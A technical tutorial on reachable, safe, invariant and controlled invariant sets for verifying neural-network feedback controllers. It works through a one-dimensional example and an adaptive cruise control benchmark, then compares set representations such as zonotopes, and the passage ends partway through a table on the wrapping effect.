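# Reachable, safe and invariant sets in verifying neural-network feedback loops

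## The closed loop and the sets used to describe it

A neural feedback loop is a dynamical system whose input at each time step comes from a neural network. The network takes the current state (say, the height and speed of a drone) and outputs the next command (say, the thrust). Verifying such a loop means proving that it stays within its limits, or settles at its target, from every starting state in a given range. Many methods do this with sets of states. An algorithm computes a region that contains every state the system can reach, or every state from which it can fail, or a region that the system never leaves. The proof then requires checking that one region lies inside another, or that two regions share no states. The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) uses the name "neural feedback loop". "Neural feedback system" and "neural network control system" mean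 the same thing.

### State, input and closed-loop map

The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant well enough to predict what it does next. For a cart on a track that means position and velocity, since position alone does not determine where the cart will be a moment later. The *input* u is whatever the controller may set, such as a motor force. The *plant* is the physical system, and a rule x⁺ = f(x, u) models it by giving the state one time step later. The *controller* is the rule that picks u from x. When the controller is a network N, substituting u = N(x) gives

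x⁺ = F(x), where F(x) = f(x, N(x)).

F is the *closed-loop map*. It has no free input, so the starting state x determines every later state, and the state after k steps is Fᵏ(x), or F applied k times. The network's output changes the state, and the new state is the network's next input, so verifying the loop takes more than a bound on the outputs of the network in isolation.

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show all the sets exactly. Take

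x⁺ = 1.5x + u.

With u = 0 the state grows by half at every step, so any nonzero error runs away, like the tilt of a pole balanced on a fingertip. The controller is a network with two hidden neurons,

u = N(x) = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Below x = −1 both ReLU terms are zero and u = 1. Between −1 and 1 only ReLU(x + 1) is nonzero, and u = 1 − (x + 1) = −x. Above 1 both are nonzero, and u = 1 − (x + 1) + (x − 1) = −1. So the network outputs −x, clipped to the interval [−1, 1]. Put into the plant, this gives a closed-loop map with three straight pieces:

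- F(x) = 1.5x + 1 for x ≤ −1
- F(x) = 0.5x for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- F(x) = 1.5x − 1 for x ≥ 1

Suppose x must stay within [−3, 3] and the actuator can deliver any input of magnitude up to 1.2, slightly more than this network ever outputs.

Solving F(x) = x on each piece gives three equilibria: 0, 2 and −2. For x ≥ 1 the map also satisfies F(x) − 2 = 1.5(x − 2), so the distance from 2 grows by half at each step, on whichever side of 2 the state started. Most of the exact numbers below follow from that one identity. (The map is symmetric, so the same holds around −2.)

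### Why simulated runs cannot prove the claim

The obvious way to check a controller is to simulate it many times. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry widely uses such sampling because it scales well, but that it gives no formal guarantee. The small system shows how sampling can go wrong.

The loop is unsafe for the starting range [−2.001, 2.001], because every start beyond 2 drifts outward and eventually passes 3. But these bad starts fill only 0.002 of the range's total length of 4.002, so a thousand uniformly random starts all miss them with probability (4/4.002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. Even a simulation that begins at a bad start can miss the violation if it is too short. The run from 2.001 takes 18 steps to pass 3, but the run from 2.000001 takes 35, so a 30-step simulation from 2.000001 ends at about 2.19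 without a violation.

More samples and longer runs reduce this problem but can't remove it, because a finite list of runs covers only finitely many of infinitely many states. Runs can contribute to a proof if someone adds a bound on how far apart F can move two nearby states (here, their distance grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per step), but the proof then depends on that bound, which is already a statement about whole sets. A single simulated run that breaks the limit is enough to show that the system doesn't always stay within it. For this reason, the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classifies the deliberate search for such runs as "falsification", separate from verification.

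### Activation regions

Exact statements about whole sets are possible for ReLU networks because these networks are piecewise affine. (An affine function is a linear one plus a constant.) At a given state, each hidden neuron is either on, passing its argument through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, record this as an *activation pattern*, a one or a zero for every neuron. For a fixed pattern, every ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the whole network is a single affine function of x.

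The states that share a pattern also form a polytope, a region with flat faces, called the *activation region*. A neuron in the first layer is on where an affine function of x is at least zero, which is a half-space. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the argument of each second-layer neuron is also affine in x, so its on-off condition is again a linear inequality. The same holds for each later layer once the patterns of the earlier layers are fixed. The activation region is the intersection of all these half-spaces.

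The two-neuron network has 2² = 4 conceivable patterns but only three regions: x ≤ −1, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and x ≥ 1. The fourth pattern is impossible because it would need both x + 1 < 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0. Neighbouring regions can share an endpoint because their formulas agree there. The region containing the equilibrium 0, here [−1, 1], is called the *equilibrium region*. Inside it the loop is x⁺ = 0.5x, so linear control theory applies for as long as the state stays there.

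Karg and Lucia give 2ⁿ as the maximum number of patterns for n neurons, and this exponential growth is why people are usually pessimistic about exact methods. The true count is often far lower. Karg and Lucia's own case study has two states and one hidden layer of ten neurons, which gives a maximum of 1,024 patterns. But each neuron switches along at most one straight line in the plane of states, and ten lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 pieces. For deep networks, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the expected number of regions at random initialisation is well below the exponential maximum. In their experiments, the count also stayed low through training. They also point out that authors often conflate activation regions with linear regions. The two differ when neighbouring activation regions have the same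 affine law, for example because the neuron that switches between them has an outgoing weight of zero.

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) presents an algorithm that converts a ReLU network into an explicit list of its affine pieces. The algorithm then uses this list to compute reachable sets, invariant sets and regions of attraction.

### Where the system may be, where it starts and where it goes

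The *constraint set* X contains the states that the requirement allows, here [−3, 3]. Membership depends only on the current state, so 2.9 is in X even though the next state, F(2.9) = 3.35, is outside it. The *initial set* X₀ contains the states from which a run may start.

The *forward reachable set* after k steps is

Rₖ(X₀) = {Fᵏ(x) : x ∈ X₀}.

The reachable set Rₖ is the set of states the loop can be in after exactly k steps from a start in X₀. Let X₀ = [1, 1.6]. Since F is continuous and increasing, it maps an interval to the interval between the images of its endpoints, which gives R₁ = [0.5, 1.4], R₂ = [0.25, 1.1] and R₃ = [0.125, 0.65]. The loop therefore reaches the equilibrium region in three steps from every start in X₀, and proving this for infinitely many starts took six evaluations of F. With several states and hundreds of neurons, endpoint arithmetic no longer works, and tools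 usually compute an outer approximation instead, which is a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set.

The *backward reachable set* runs the question the other way. Given a target set T, it is

Bₖ(T) = {x : Fᵏ(x) ∈ T}.

Let T be the set of failure states, x > 3. A state reaches T in one step if 1.5x − 1 > 3, which means x > 8/3, or about 2.67. It reaches T in two steps if x > 22/9, or about 2.44. For k steps, the threshold is 2 + (2/3)ᵏ, which decreases towards 2 as k grows.

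So far each state has one successor. If a disturbance acts on the loop, a state has many, and "leads to T" splits into two readings. Akinwande and colleagues write next(x, k) for the set of all states that x can lead to in k steps and define

- the states that *may* reach T: next(x, k) ∩ T ≠ ∅, so there exists a disturbance that brings the state into T
- the states that *must* reach T: next(x, k) ⊆ T, so every disturbance does

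With an unknown disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 added to the small system, failure in one step is possible when x > 2.6 ("may") and certain when x > 2.73 ("must"). Safety analysis needs the "may" version when T is a set of failures, since one bad disturbance is enough to cause harm, but the "must" version when T is a goal.

The set also depends on whether u can be any admissible value or only the network's own output. If u can be any admissible value, then from every x > 1.2 some input causes failure in one step, because 1.5x + 1.2 > 3. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) uses "backward reachable set" only for this some-input version and calls the version with the network's own input a "backprojection set". The some-input version is useful when the controller does not exist yet or is a black box. For a known network, it grossly overestimates the set of states that lead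 to failure, putting the threshold at 1.2 instead of 2.67.

### The sets in which the state can stay

An *invariant set* Ω is one that the closed loop never leaves once inside:

for every x ∈ Ω, F(x) ∈ Ω.

Invariance is valuable because checking a single step is enough to prove, by induction, that a trajectory starting in the set never leaves it. The interval [−1, 1] is invariant, since F maps it onto [−0.5, 0.5], but the constraint set [−3, 3] is not, since F(3) = 3.5.

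Invariance alone does not imply stability. *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* (Blanchini and Miani, 2008) gives the example of positive systems, in which nonnegative states stay nonnegative whether or not the system is stable. The small system is one of these. The half-line x ≥ 0 is invariant under F, but a state that starts at 2.1 diverges to infinity.

The *safe set* S consists of the states from which this closed loop never leaves the constraint set:

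S = {x : for every k ≥ 0, Fᵏ(x) ∈ X}.

Equivalently, S is the largest invariant set inside X. If a run from x never leaves X, neither does the run from F(x), so S is invariant. Runs that start in any other invariant subset of X also stay in X, so that subset lies inside S. In the example, F maps [−2, 2] onto itself, so no run that starts there leaves it. From any x > 2, the state after k steps is 2 + 1.5ᵏ(x − 2), which eventually exceeds 3. So S = [−2, 2].

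A *controlled invariant set* C replaces the network's input by the best available one. With U for the set of admissible inputs,

for every x ∈ C there exists u ∈ U such that f(x, u) ∈ C.

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, define the largest such set within X as the union of all of them. The union works because each state can keep using the input that served it in its own set. (In their systems the network models part of the plant instead of acting as the controller, but the definition is the same.)

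For the small system, the admissible inputs are U = [−1.2, 1.2]. The input u = −0.5x holds the state constant and is admissible whenever |x| ≤ 2.4, so [−2.4, 2.4] is controlled invariant. Above 2.4, even the strongest corrective input gives 1.5x − 1.2, and the distance from 2.4 grows by half at each step, so the state eventually leaves [−3, 3] whatever the controller does. The largest controlled invariant set is therefore [−2.4, 2.4]. This set depends on the plant and the limits, not on the network, so no controller's safe set can extend beyond it. Retraining this controller could widen its safe set by at most 0.4 on each side, whatever the architecture or amount of data.

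The *region of attraction* of the equilibrium 0 consists of the states from which the loop converges to it:

{x : for every ε > 0 there exists K such that |Fᵏ(x)| < ε for every k ≥ K}.

If the state starts between 1 and 2, its distance from 2 grows by 50% at each step until the state is 1 or less. After that, the state halves at every step. A state that starts at 2 stays there, and one that starts above 2 diverges. The region of attraction is therefore the open interval (−2, 2).

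### Why no two of them coincide

In this system the five sets are strictly nested, with [−1, 1] ⊂ (−2, 2) ⊂ [−2, 2] ⊂ [−2.4, 2.4] ⊂ [−3, 3].

| State | Belongs to | But not to | What happens from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | constraint set | largest controlled invariant set | with the best input, −1.2, at each step: 2.85, then 3.075 |
| 2.2 | largest controlled invariant set | safe set | with the network: 2.3, 2.45, 2.675, 3.0125; a constant input of −1.1 would have held it at 2.2 |
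| 2 | safe set | region of attraction | stays at 2 forever |
| 1.5 | region of attraction | equilibrium region | 1.25, 0.875, 0.4375 and on towards 0 |

From the state 2.7, the loop violates the constraint because the actuator is too weak. From 2.2, it does so because the network's output stops at 1, although the actuator allows 1.2. From 2, the loop satisfies the constraint but does not converge, so constraint satisfaction and stability need separate proofs. From 1.5, the loop converges even though it is not linear at first.

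The order of the nesting depends partly on the numbers chosen. If the constraint set is tightened to [−1.5, 1.5], F maps it into [−1.25, 1.25], so the constraint set, the safe set and the largest controlled invariant set all become [−1.5, 1.5]. The region of attraction is still (−2, 2), which now contains all three. A run from 1.8 converges to 0, but its initial state already violates the requirement.

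### Origins, and words that change meaning

The oldest of these ideas is Nagumo's 1942 theorem that, in continuous time, a closed set is invariant exactly when the motion at every boundary point is directed into the set or along its edge. Many mathematicians later rediscovered it independently, according to *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020). Checking only the boundary is not enough in discrete time, where a state can jump from the middle of a set to the outside. For example, under x⁺ = 5x(1 − x), both endpoints of [0, 1] map to 0, but 0.5 maps to 1.25.

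In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (1971), Bertsekas and Rhodes studied how feedback can guarantee that the state of a discrete-time system with inputs and disturbances lies in a specified region. In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (1972), Bertsekas extended the question to an infinite horizon and identified the largest subset of a region in which feedback can hold the state forever. In viability theory, which dates from 1976 and is set out in a 1991 book by Jean-Pierre Aubin, the corresponding set is the "viability kernel", the states from which at least one evolution stays within the constraints. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) is the standard survey. Blanchini and Miani add that engineers had dropped these methods for a time because the computers of the day were not powerful enough for them.

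The vocabulary is inconsistent because of these mixed origins, and two terms cause particular confusion. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses "safe set" for the constraint set, which is [−3, 3] for the small system. Starting in a safe set of this kind does not guarantee that the state will still be in it after the next step. Karg and Lucia use "control-invariant" for a set that is invariant under the network itself, with the network's outputs within the input limits. The interval [−2, 2] meets their definition but [−2.4, 2.4] does not, while both meet the definition of Ye and colleagues.

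The invariance kernel is much stricter than the safe set, although the terms sound similar. *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems* (Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn, 2012) defines it as the largest subset that is invariant for arbitrary inputs. For the small system it is empty, because from any x ≥ 0 a constant input of 1.2 takes the state to at least 1.2, then at least 3, then at least 5.7. From any x ≤ 0, a constant input of −1.2 does the same in the negative direction.

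## From a written requirement to an inclusion test

Before an algorithm can check the requirement "the car keeps its distance for five seconds", a specification must use sets or numbers to define how large the distance is, where the cars start, and what the car in front does. A proof covers only the cases inside those sets.

### The cruise control requirement as sets

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify control systems. In its adaptive cruise control benchmark, a neural network sets the acceleration of the "ego" car, which follows a lead car that suddenly brakes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations and numbers, and *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) rewrites them as sets. The six state variables are the position x, speed v and acceleration a of the lead car (subscript l) and of the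 ego car (subscript e), in metres and seconds.

| Part of the specification | Cruise control benchmark |
|---|---|
| Constraint set | x_l − x_e ≥ 10 + 1.4v_e |
| Unsafe set | x_l − x_e < 10 + 1.4v_e |
| Goal set | none, so every state counts as a goal |
| Initial set | x_l in [90, 110], v_l in [32, 32.2], x_e in [10, 11], v_e in [30, 30.2], both accelerations 0 |
| Input limits | no numerical limit given |
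| Disturbance set | only zero; the lead car's acceleration command is fixed at −2 |
| Horizon | 5 seconds with a new command every 0.1 seconds, so 50 steps |

At 30 m/s the required distance is 52 m. The initial gap is between 79 and 100 m, so every initial state satisfies the constraint. The formula is much stricter than the collision check that Sasaki and colleagues describe as the aim, since a loop can violate it with the cars still 50 m apart.

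The lead car's command is a single number, so a proof does not cover a lead car that brakes harder. Covering that case would mean replacing the number with a range of commands, which would act as a disturbance set. The competition's unicycle benchmark has such a set, an unknown error of up to 10⁻⁴ in the vehicle's acceleration.

When the network is known, the state x determines the command N(x), so input limits can be treated as constraints on the state. The constraint set then contains only the states in X for which N(x) lies in U. In the one-dimensional example, the network's output never exceeds 1 in magnitude and the actuator can deliver 1.2, so this condition removes no states.

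The horizon involves an implicit choice about how to model time. The cars move in continuous time, and the usual discrete version replaces the differential equation ẋ = f(x) with x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))Δt. A proof about that map covers 51 instants but not the motion between them, and the map is an approximation. The choice of model can change the verification result. Three competition tools verify the single-pendulum benchmark in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues report in *Closing the Loop* that the specification fails for the discrete version.

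A formal encoding can also omit part of the written requirement. The competition's quadrotor has to bring its altitude into the band [0.94, 1.06] and remain there. *Closing the Loop* encodes this as a goal set with no unsafe set, under a definition that requires the drone to be in the goal set only at some step within the horizon. A drone that climbed through the band and kept climbing would satisfy that formula. An unsafe set that depends on time can express the requirement to remain. The single-pendulum benchmark uses one to require that the angle lie in [0, 1] from step 10 to step 20, with no restriction before that.

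### Reach and avoid, forward and backward

Write A for the unsafe set, G for the goal set and, from here on, T for the number of steps in the horizon. As before, next(x, k) is the set of states that x can lead to in k steps, and Rₖ(X₀) collects these over all starts in X₀. Akinwande and colleagues state both properties in two forms. The forward form follows the starts onwards:

- avoid: for every k ≤ T, Rₖ(X₀) ∩ A = ∅
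- reach: for every x ∈ X₀ there exists k ≤ T such that next(x, k) ⊆ G

The backward form starts from A or G and asks which states lead there:

- avoid: for every k ≤ T, X₀ contains no state that may reach A in k steps
- reach: there exists k ≤ T such that every state in X₀ must reach G in k steps

With exact sets, the two avoid properties are equivalent, since both mean that no start leads to A, but the two reach properties differ. The backward one requires all starts to be in G at the same step k, while the forward one lets each start reach G at its own step. Take X₀ = [0.4, 0.8] and G = [0.25, 0.5] in the one-dimensional example, where the state halves at every step. Starts up to 0.5 are already in G, and the others arrive one step later, so the forward property holds. But when the trajectory from 0.8 enters G, the one from 0.4 is at 0.2, below G, so no single k works. The two reach properties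 become equivalent if the backward test instead checks that the union of the backward sets over all k ≤ T contains X₀.

It is easy to use the wrong backward set. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, define a state's membership by "must" for both properties. For the avoid property this is too weak once there is a disturbance. With one of up to 0.1 in the one-dimensional example, it would pass the starts [2.62, 2.7], all of which may exceed 3 at the next step. (The optimisation problem in the same paper lets the solver choose the disturbance, so it does bound the right set.)

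### Which way each set may err

Exact sets are rarely available, so the test has to remain valid when a computed set replaces the true one. If the test requires the true set to lie inside another set, or to share no states with it, the computed set must contain the true set. For example, if a set that contains Rₖ lies inside G, then Rₖ lies inside G too. If the test requires the true set to contain another set, the computed set must lie inside the true set.

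*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies the rule to forward sets. Its test returns "verified" if the last computed set lies inside the goal and every computed set is disjoint from the avoid set for that step. Outer approximations are enough for both checks. For backward sets, the choice between outer and inner approximations depends on the target. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) uses outer approximations when the target is an obstacle, because leaving out a dangerous state would be an error. It needs inner approximations when the target is a goal, because a state included by mistake might never reach the goal.

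No finite list of forward reachable sets directly covers all time, so a claim about all time needs something else, such as an invariant set. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, propose a method for finding an invariant set for a given AI-controlled system. They argue that if the set contains no unsafe state, the authorities can be assured that the system is trustworthy. This conclusion also requires every initial state to lie in the set.

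| Claim | Set to compute | Approximate from | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid A for T steps | forward sets R₀ to R_T, or the states that may reach A within T steps | outside | forward sets disjoint from A, or backward set disjoint from X₀ | unknown: the overlap may contain no state that the loop can produce |
| Reach G within T steps | forward set Rₖ for some k ≤ T, or the states that must reach G in k steps | outside for the forward set, inside for the backward set | Rₖ ⊆ G, or X₀ ⊆ backward set | unknown: the sets may be too coarse, or the starts may arrive at different times |
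| Stay in X for ever | an invariant set Ω | inside the safe set for Ω, outside for its image F(Ω) | X₀ ⊆ Ω ⊆ X and F(Ω) ⊆ Ω | unknown: this Ω gives no proof, but another may |
| Converge to the equilibrium | region of attraction | inside | X₀ ⊆ computed region | unknown: the true region may be larger |

The condition in the third row, F(Ω) ⊆ Ω, is awkward because Ω appears on both sides. Enlarging Ω also enlarges its image, and shrinking Ω shrinks the set that must contain the image.

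### Verified, falsified and unknown

A successful check gives the verdict "verified", but a check that fails on an approximation does not show that the requirement is violated. Suppose the one-dimensional loop starts in [0, 2] and a crude method bounds the state and the network's output separately. The state lies in [0, 2] and the output in [−1, 0], so the method bounds 1.5x + u by [−1, 3]. On [−1, 3] the output lies in [−1, 1], so the next bound is [−2.5, 5.5], which overlaps the failure states x > 3. But F maps [0, 2] onto itself, so the state never exceeds 2. The first bound reaches 3 because the method pairs the state 2 with an output of 0, although the network outputs −1 at that state.

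*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) calls such false alarms "spurious counterexamples". The right verdict in such cases is "unknown", which a tighter calculation may change to "verified". In the 2026 competition, the tool CORA returned "unknown" for one double-pendulum controller, which two other tools verified after splitting the initial set into 225 and 72 pieces respectively.

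Proving that a loop is unsafe requires an inner approximation of a forward set. The loop can reach every state in this approximation, so it is unsafe if any of these states is in A. For linear systems, Wetzlinger and colleagues compute inner and outer approximations and refine them until one of them proves the system safe or unsafe. The simplest inner approximation of Rₖ(X₀) is a single point, the state that a simulated run reaches after k steps. If the loop has disturbances, the run may use any admissible sequence of them.

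A violating run counts only if the system can actually produce it. A simulator rounds its numbers and, in continuous time, only approximates the solution of the differential equation. In the one-dimensional example, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in a state that should be exactly 2 grows past 1 in 91 steps, and the simulated run then leaves [−3, 3] although the true one stays at 2. As Sasaki and colleagues put it, "simulations are not sound", so CORA recomputes a violating run with sets before it reports a violation.

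One finite run can falsify three of the four claims in the table, by entering A, by missing G at every step up to T, or by leaving X. Convergence is harder to refute. A run that is still far from the equilibrium after a million steps might converge later, so a refutation needs an argument about the rest of the run. This is easy for the run that starts at 2, because 2 is an equilibrium and the run stays there.

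### A finite horizon does not cover all time

The one-dimensional run from 2.001 does not pass 3 until step 18. For the starts [−2.001, 2.001], a tool with T = 17 therefore correctly returns "verified", but this result does not cover step 18.

The cruise control benchmark has the same limitation. Suppose the ego car ignores the lead car and holds its speed, starting from the worst state in the initial set, where the gap is 79 m, the lead car's speed is 32 m/s and the ego car's is 30.2 m/s. The lead car's acceleration settles near −2 m/s² within about two seconds. After five seconds the gap is still about 67 m, and the required distance is 52.28 m, so a controller that never brakes passes the test. The gap falls below the required distance after about 6.6 seconds, and the cars collide after about ten. A "verified" result on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned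 to brake.

A finite calculation can prove a claim about all time if it ends in an invariant set inside X. In the one-dimensional loop, every trajectory that starts in [1, 1.6] reaches the invariant interval [−1, 1] within three steps, and the earlier forward sets lie inside X, so no later step needs checking.

### Approximations of invariant sets

An outer approximation of an invariant set need not be invariant. For example, stopping a calculation after three steps gives the states that stay within [−3, 3] for three steps, which are those with |x| ≤ 2 + (2/3)³, or about 2.296. Rounding outwards gives [−2.3, 2.3], which contains the whole safe set [−2, 2]. But a run that starts at 2.2 is outside this interval after two steps, at 2.45, and eventually violates the constraint. The interval can still be used to rule out starting states, because any run that starts outside it violates the constraint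 within three steps.

Decardi-Nelson and Liu (2020), in *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems*, show the same effect on a grid. Their method divides the constraint set into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first can land in the second. It then discards every cell from which all paths end outside the constraint set. The remaining cells are guaranteed to contain the largest invariant set. In their nine-cell illustration, six cells remain, but two of them also have arrows to discarded cells, so the union of the six is "not actually forward invariant".

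A subset of an invariant set can also fail the inclusion test. The interval [1.5, 1.6] lies inside [−2, 2], but F maps it to [1.25, 1.4], which does not overlap it. The states in [1.5, 1.6] are still safe for ever, and they all converge to 0. The proof of their safety comes from the larger set, because a one-step check on [1.5, 1.6] alone cannot establish it.

For this reason Ye and colleagues require their inner approximation to be controlled invariant itself. They divide the constraint set into boxes that are certainly inside the largest controlled invariant set, certainly outside it, or undetermined. The boxes certainly inside form a controlled invariant set. Adding the undetermined ones gives the outer approximation, which is not guaranteed to be controlled invariant. *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems* (2013) instead computes an inner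 approximation such that runs starting in it stay there until they reach a target set. If the target is invariant, the union of the approximation and the target is also invariant.

The direction reverses for the *smallest* invariant set around an equilibrium. With a disturbance of up to 0.1, the one-dimensional loop no longer settles at 0, and the smallest invariant interval around 0 is [−0.2, 0.2], since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The smaller interval [−0.1, 0.1] is not invariant, because with the disturbance the state can move from 0.1 to 0.15, but the larger interval [−0.3, 0.3] is. *Invariance in Constrained Switching* (2017) finds the same pattern in systems that switch between several laws of motion. Its inner approximations are invariant only if they are exact, while the outer ones it constructs are always invariant. Not every larger interval is invariant, however. In [−1.9, 1.9], for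 example, the state can move from 1.9 to 1.95.

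## Choosing the shape used to store a set

Two numbers are enough to store an interval, so the sets in the one-dimensional loop could be exact at every step. With two or more state variables, the exact reachable set can have many faces, curve, or bend inwards, but a program still has to store it as a finite list of numbers. The program therefore works with one family of shapes. The family is *closed* under an operation if applying the operation to members always gives another member, which the program can store exactly. When a result is not a member, the program has to enclose it in one, which adds states that the loop cannot reach.

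### Boxes, polytopes and ellipsoids

A *box* bounds each state variable separately:

{x : l ≤ x ≤ u}.

A *polytope* can also have slanted faces, and there are two ways to write one down. The half-space form lists the faces, with one inequality per row of H:

{x : Hx ≤ h}.

The vertex form lists the corners v₁, …, vᵣ, and the polytope consists of their weighted averages:

{λ₁v₁ + … + λᵣvᵣ : every λᵢ ≥ 0, λ₁ + … + λᵣ = 1}.

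A polytope can be stored as a list of inequalities, one per face (half-space form), or as a list of corners (vertex form), and the two lists can differ enormously in length. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019) point out in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* that a box in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners. With 20 states, that is 40 faces and more than a million corners. The form also determines which operations are easy. Two polytopes in half-space form can be intersected by joining their lists of inequalities, and an affine map can be applied in vertex form by mapping each corner. In the worst case, the computation needed to convert between the forms grows exponentially with the dimension.

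An *ellipsoid* needs only a centre c and a symmetric positive definite matrix Q:

{x : (x − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1}.

It is a special case of a *sublevel set* {x : V(x) ≤ γ}, the states where some function V is at most γ. Sublevel sets can have any shape, but Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, note that it is still unclear how to compute some operations on them, such as nonlinear maps.

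### Zonotopes and their extensions

A *zonotope* is the image of a cube under an affine map:

{c + Gξ : every ξⱼ lies in [−1, 1]}.

The columns of G are its *generators*, and the numbers ξⱼ are its *factors*. An affine map x ↦ Ax + b changes c to Ac + b and G to AG. The sum of two zonotopes, meaning all x + y with x in one and y in the other, is a zonotope whose centre is the sum of their centres and whose generators are those of both. Neither operation needs a list of faces, which can be very long. Kulmburg and Althoff (2021), in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, give the maximum number of faces for m generators in n dimensions as twice the binomial coefficient "m choose n − 1". A ten-dimensional zonotope with 40 generators takes 410 numbers to store but can have about 547 million faces.

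Zonotopes are not closed under intersection. Cutting one corner off a square, for example, leaves a pentagon, which is not a zonotope because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. A *constrained zonotope* solves this by adding linear equations Aξ = b on the factors. The square [−1, 1]² cut along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 can be written with x₁ = ξ₁, x₂ = ξ₂, a third factor ξ₃ whose generator is zero, and the equation ξ₁ + ξ₂ + 1.5ξ₃ = −0.5. As ξ₃ runs from −1 to 1, ξ₁ + ξ₂ runs from 1 down to −2, so the equation removes only the corner above the line. Constrained zonotopes can represent every bounded polytope, and *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) lists them as closed under affine maps, sums and intersections.

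A *star set* {c + Vα : P(α)} constrains its factors α with a logical condition P instead of equations. In neural-network verification, P is usually a list of linear inequalities, in which case a bounded star set is another way to write a polytope.

A *hybrid zonotope* adds factors that can only be −1 or 1:

{c + Gξ + G′ζ : every ξⱼ in [−1, 1], every ζⱼ in {−1, 1}, Aξ + A′ζ = b}.

Fixing the binary factors ζ of a hybrid zonotope leaves a constrained zonotope. A hybrid zonotope with p binary factors is therefore a union of up to 2ᵖ constrained zonotopes, as *zonoLAB* (2023) explains in its description of a MATLAB toolbox for these sets.

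### Curved sets and unions

A *polynomial zonotope* multiplies some of its generators by products of powers of the factors:

{c + Σᵢ (Πₖ αₖ^E(k,i)) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ : every αₖ and βⱼ in [−1, 1]}.

E is a table of whole-number exponents. For example, the generators (1, 0) for α and (0, 1) for α² give an arc of a parabola. The format in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* stores only the products that occur. In an example with 20 factors and degree 10, it needs one generator, compared with 30,045,015 in the older format.

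A *Taylor model* is a polynomial p over a domain D plus an interval I for the error:

{p(z) + y : z ∈ D, y ∈ I}.

For example, sin z differs from z − z³/6 by less than 0.0003 on [−0.5, 0.5], so a Taylor model can replace the sine there with this polynomial plus the interval [−0.0003, 0.0003]. Polynomial zonotopes can represent any set that a Taylor model describes.

A *union of boxes* can approximate any shape, but the number of boxes grows quickly with the dimension. A grid with 100 cells per axis has 10,000 cells for two state variables and 10¹² for the six state variables of the cruise control benchmark.

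In the table below, "enclosed" means that the family generally needs an outer approximation. The last column covers testing whether one member of a family lies inside another.

| Shape | Affine map | Sum | Intersection | ReLU on each coordinate | Containment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | enclosed | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | compare endpoints |
| Polytope, half-spaces | exact, cheap if the matrix is invertible | exact, expensive | exact, cheap | exact only as a union | linear programs |
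| Polytope, vertices | exact, cheap | exact, but repeated sums multiply the corners | exact, expensive | exact only as a union | linear programs |
| Ellipsoid | exact, cheap | enclosed | enclosed | enclosed | semidefinite program |
| Zonotope | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | enclosed | enclosed | co-NP-complete |
| Constrained zonotope, linear star set | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | exact only as a union | at least as hard as for zonotopes |
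| Hybrid zonotope | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | exact, with binary factors | at least as hard as for zonotopes |
| Polynomial zonotope | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | enclosed | enclosed | at least as hard as for zonotopes |
| Union of boxes | enclosed | exact, but repeated sums multiply the boxes | exact | exact | easy if both use the same grid |

Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*, add polynomial equations to the factors of a polynomial zonotope. The resulting family is closed under the table's first three operations, unions and polynomial maps. The computation these operations require grows at most polynomially with the size of the description.

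### The wrapping effect

An enclosure that is only slightly too large at one step can ruin a calculation over many steps. Consider the linear loop x⁺ = Mx with

M = [0.655, −0.460; 0.631, −0.157],

which describes a two-state neural feedback loop near its equilibrium. The eigenvalues of M are 0.249 ± 0.354i. Their modulus is 0.433, so the image of any bounded set shrinks to the origin.

Now propagate a box centred at the origin with half-widths r₁ and r₂. Since |(Mx)ᵢ| is at most |Mᵢ₁|r₁ + |Mᵢ₂|r₂, the smallest box around the image has half-widths |M|r, where |M| contains the absolute values of the entries of M. The largest eigenvalue of |M| is 0.9995, which is 1 up to the rounding of the entries. The boxes therefore hardly shrink at all:

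| Step | Half-widths of the smallest box around the true set | Half-widths when every step starts from the last box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900, 0.900 | 0.900, 0.900 |
| 1 | 1.004, 0.709 | 1.004, 0.709 |
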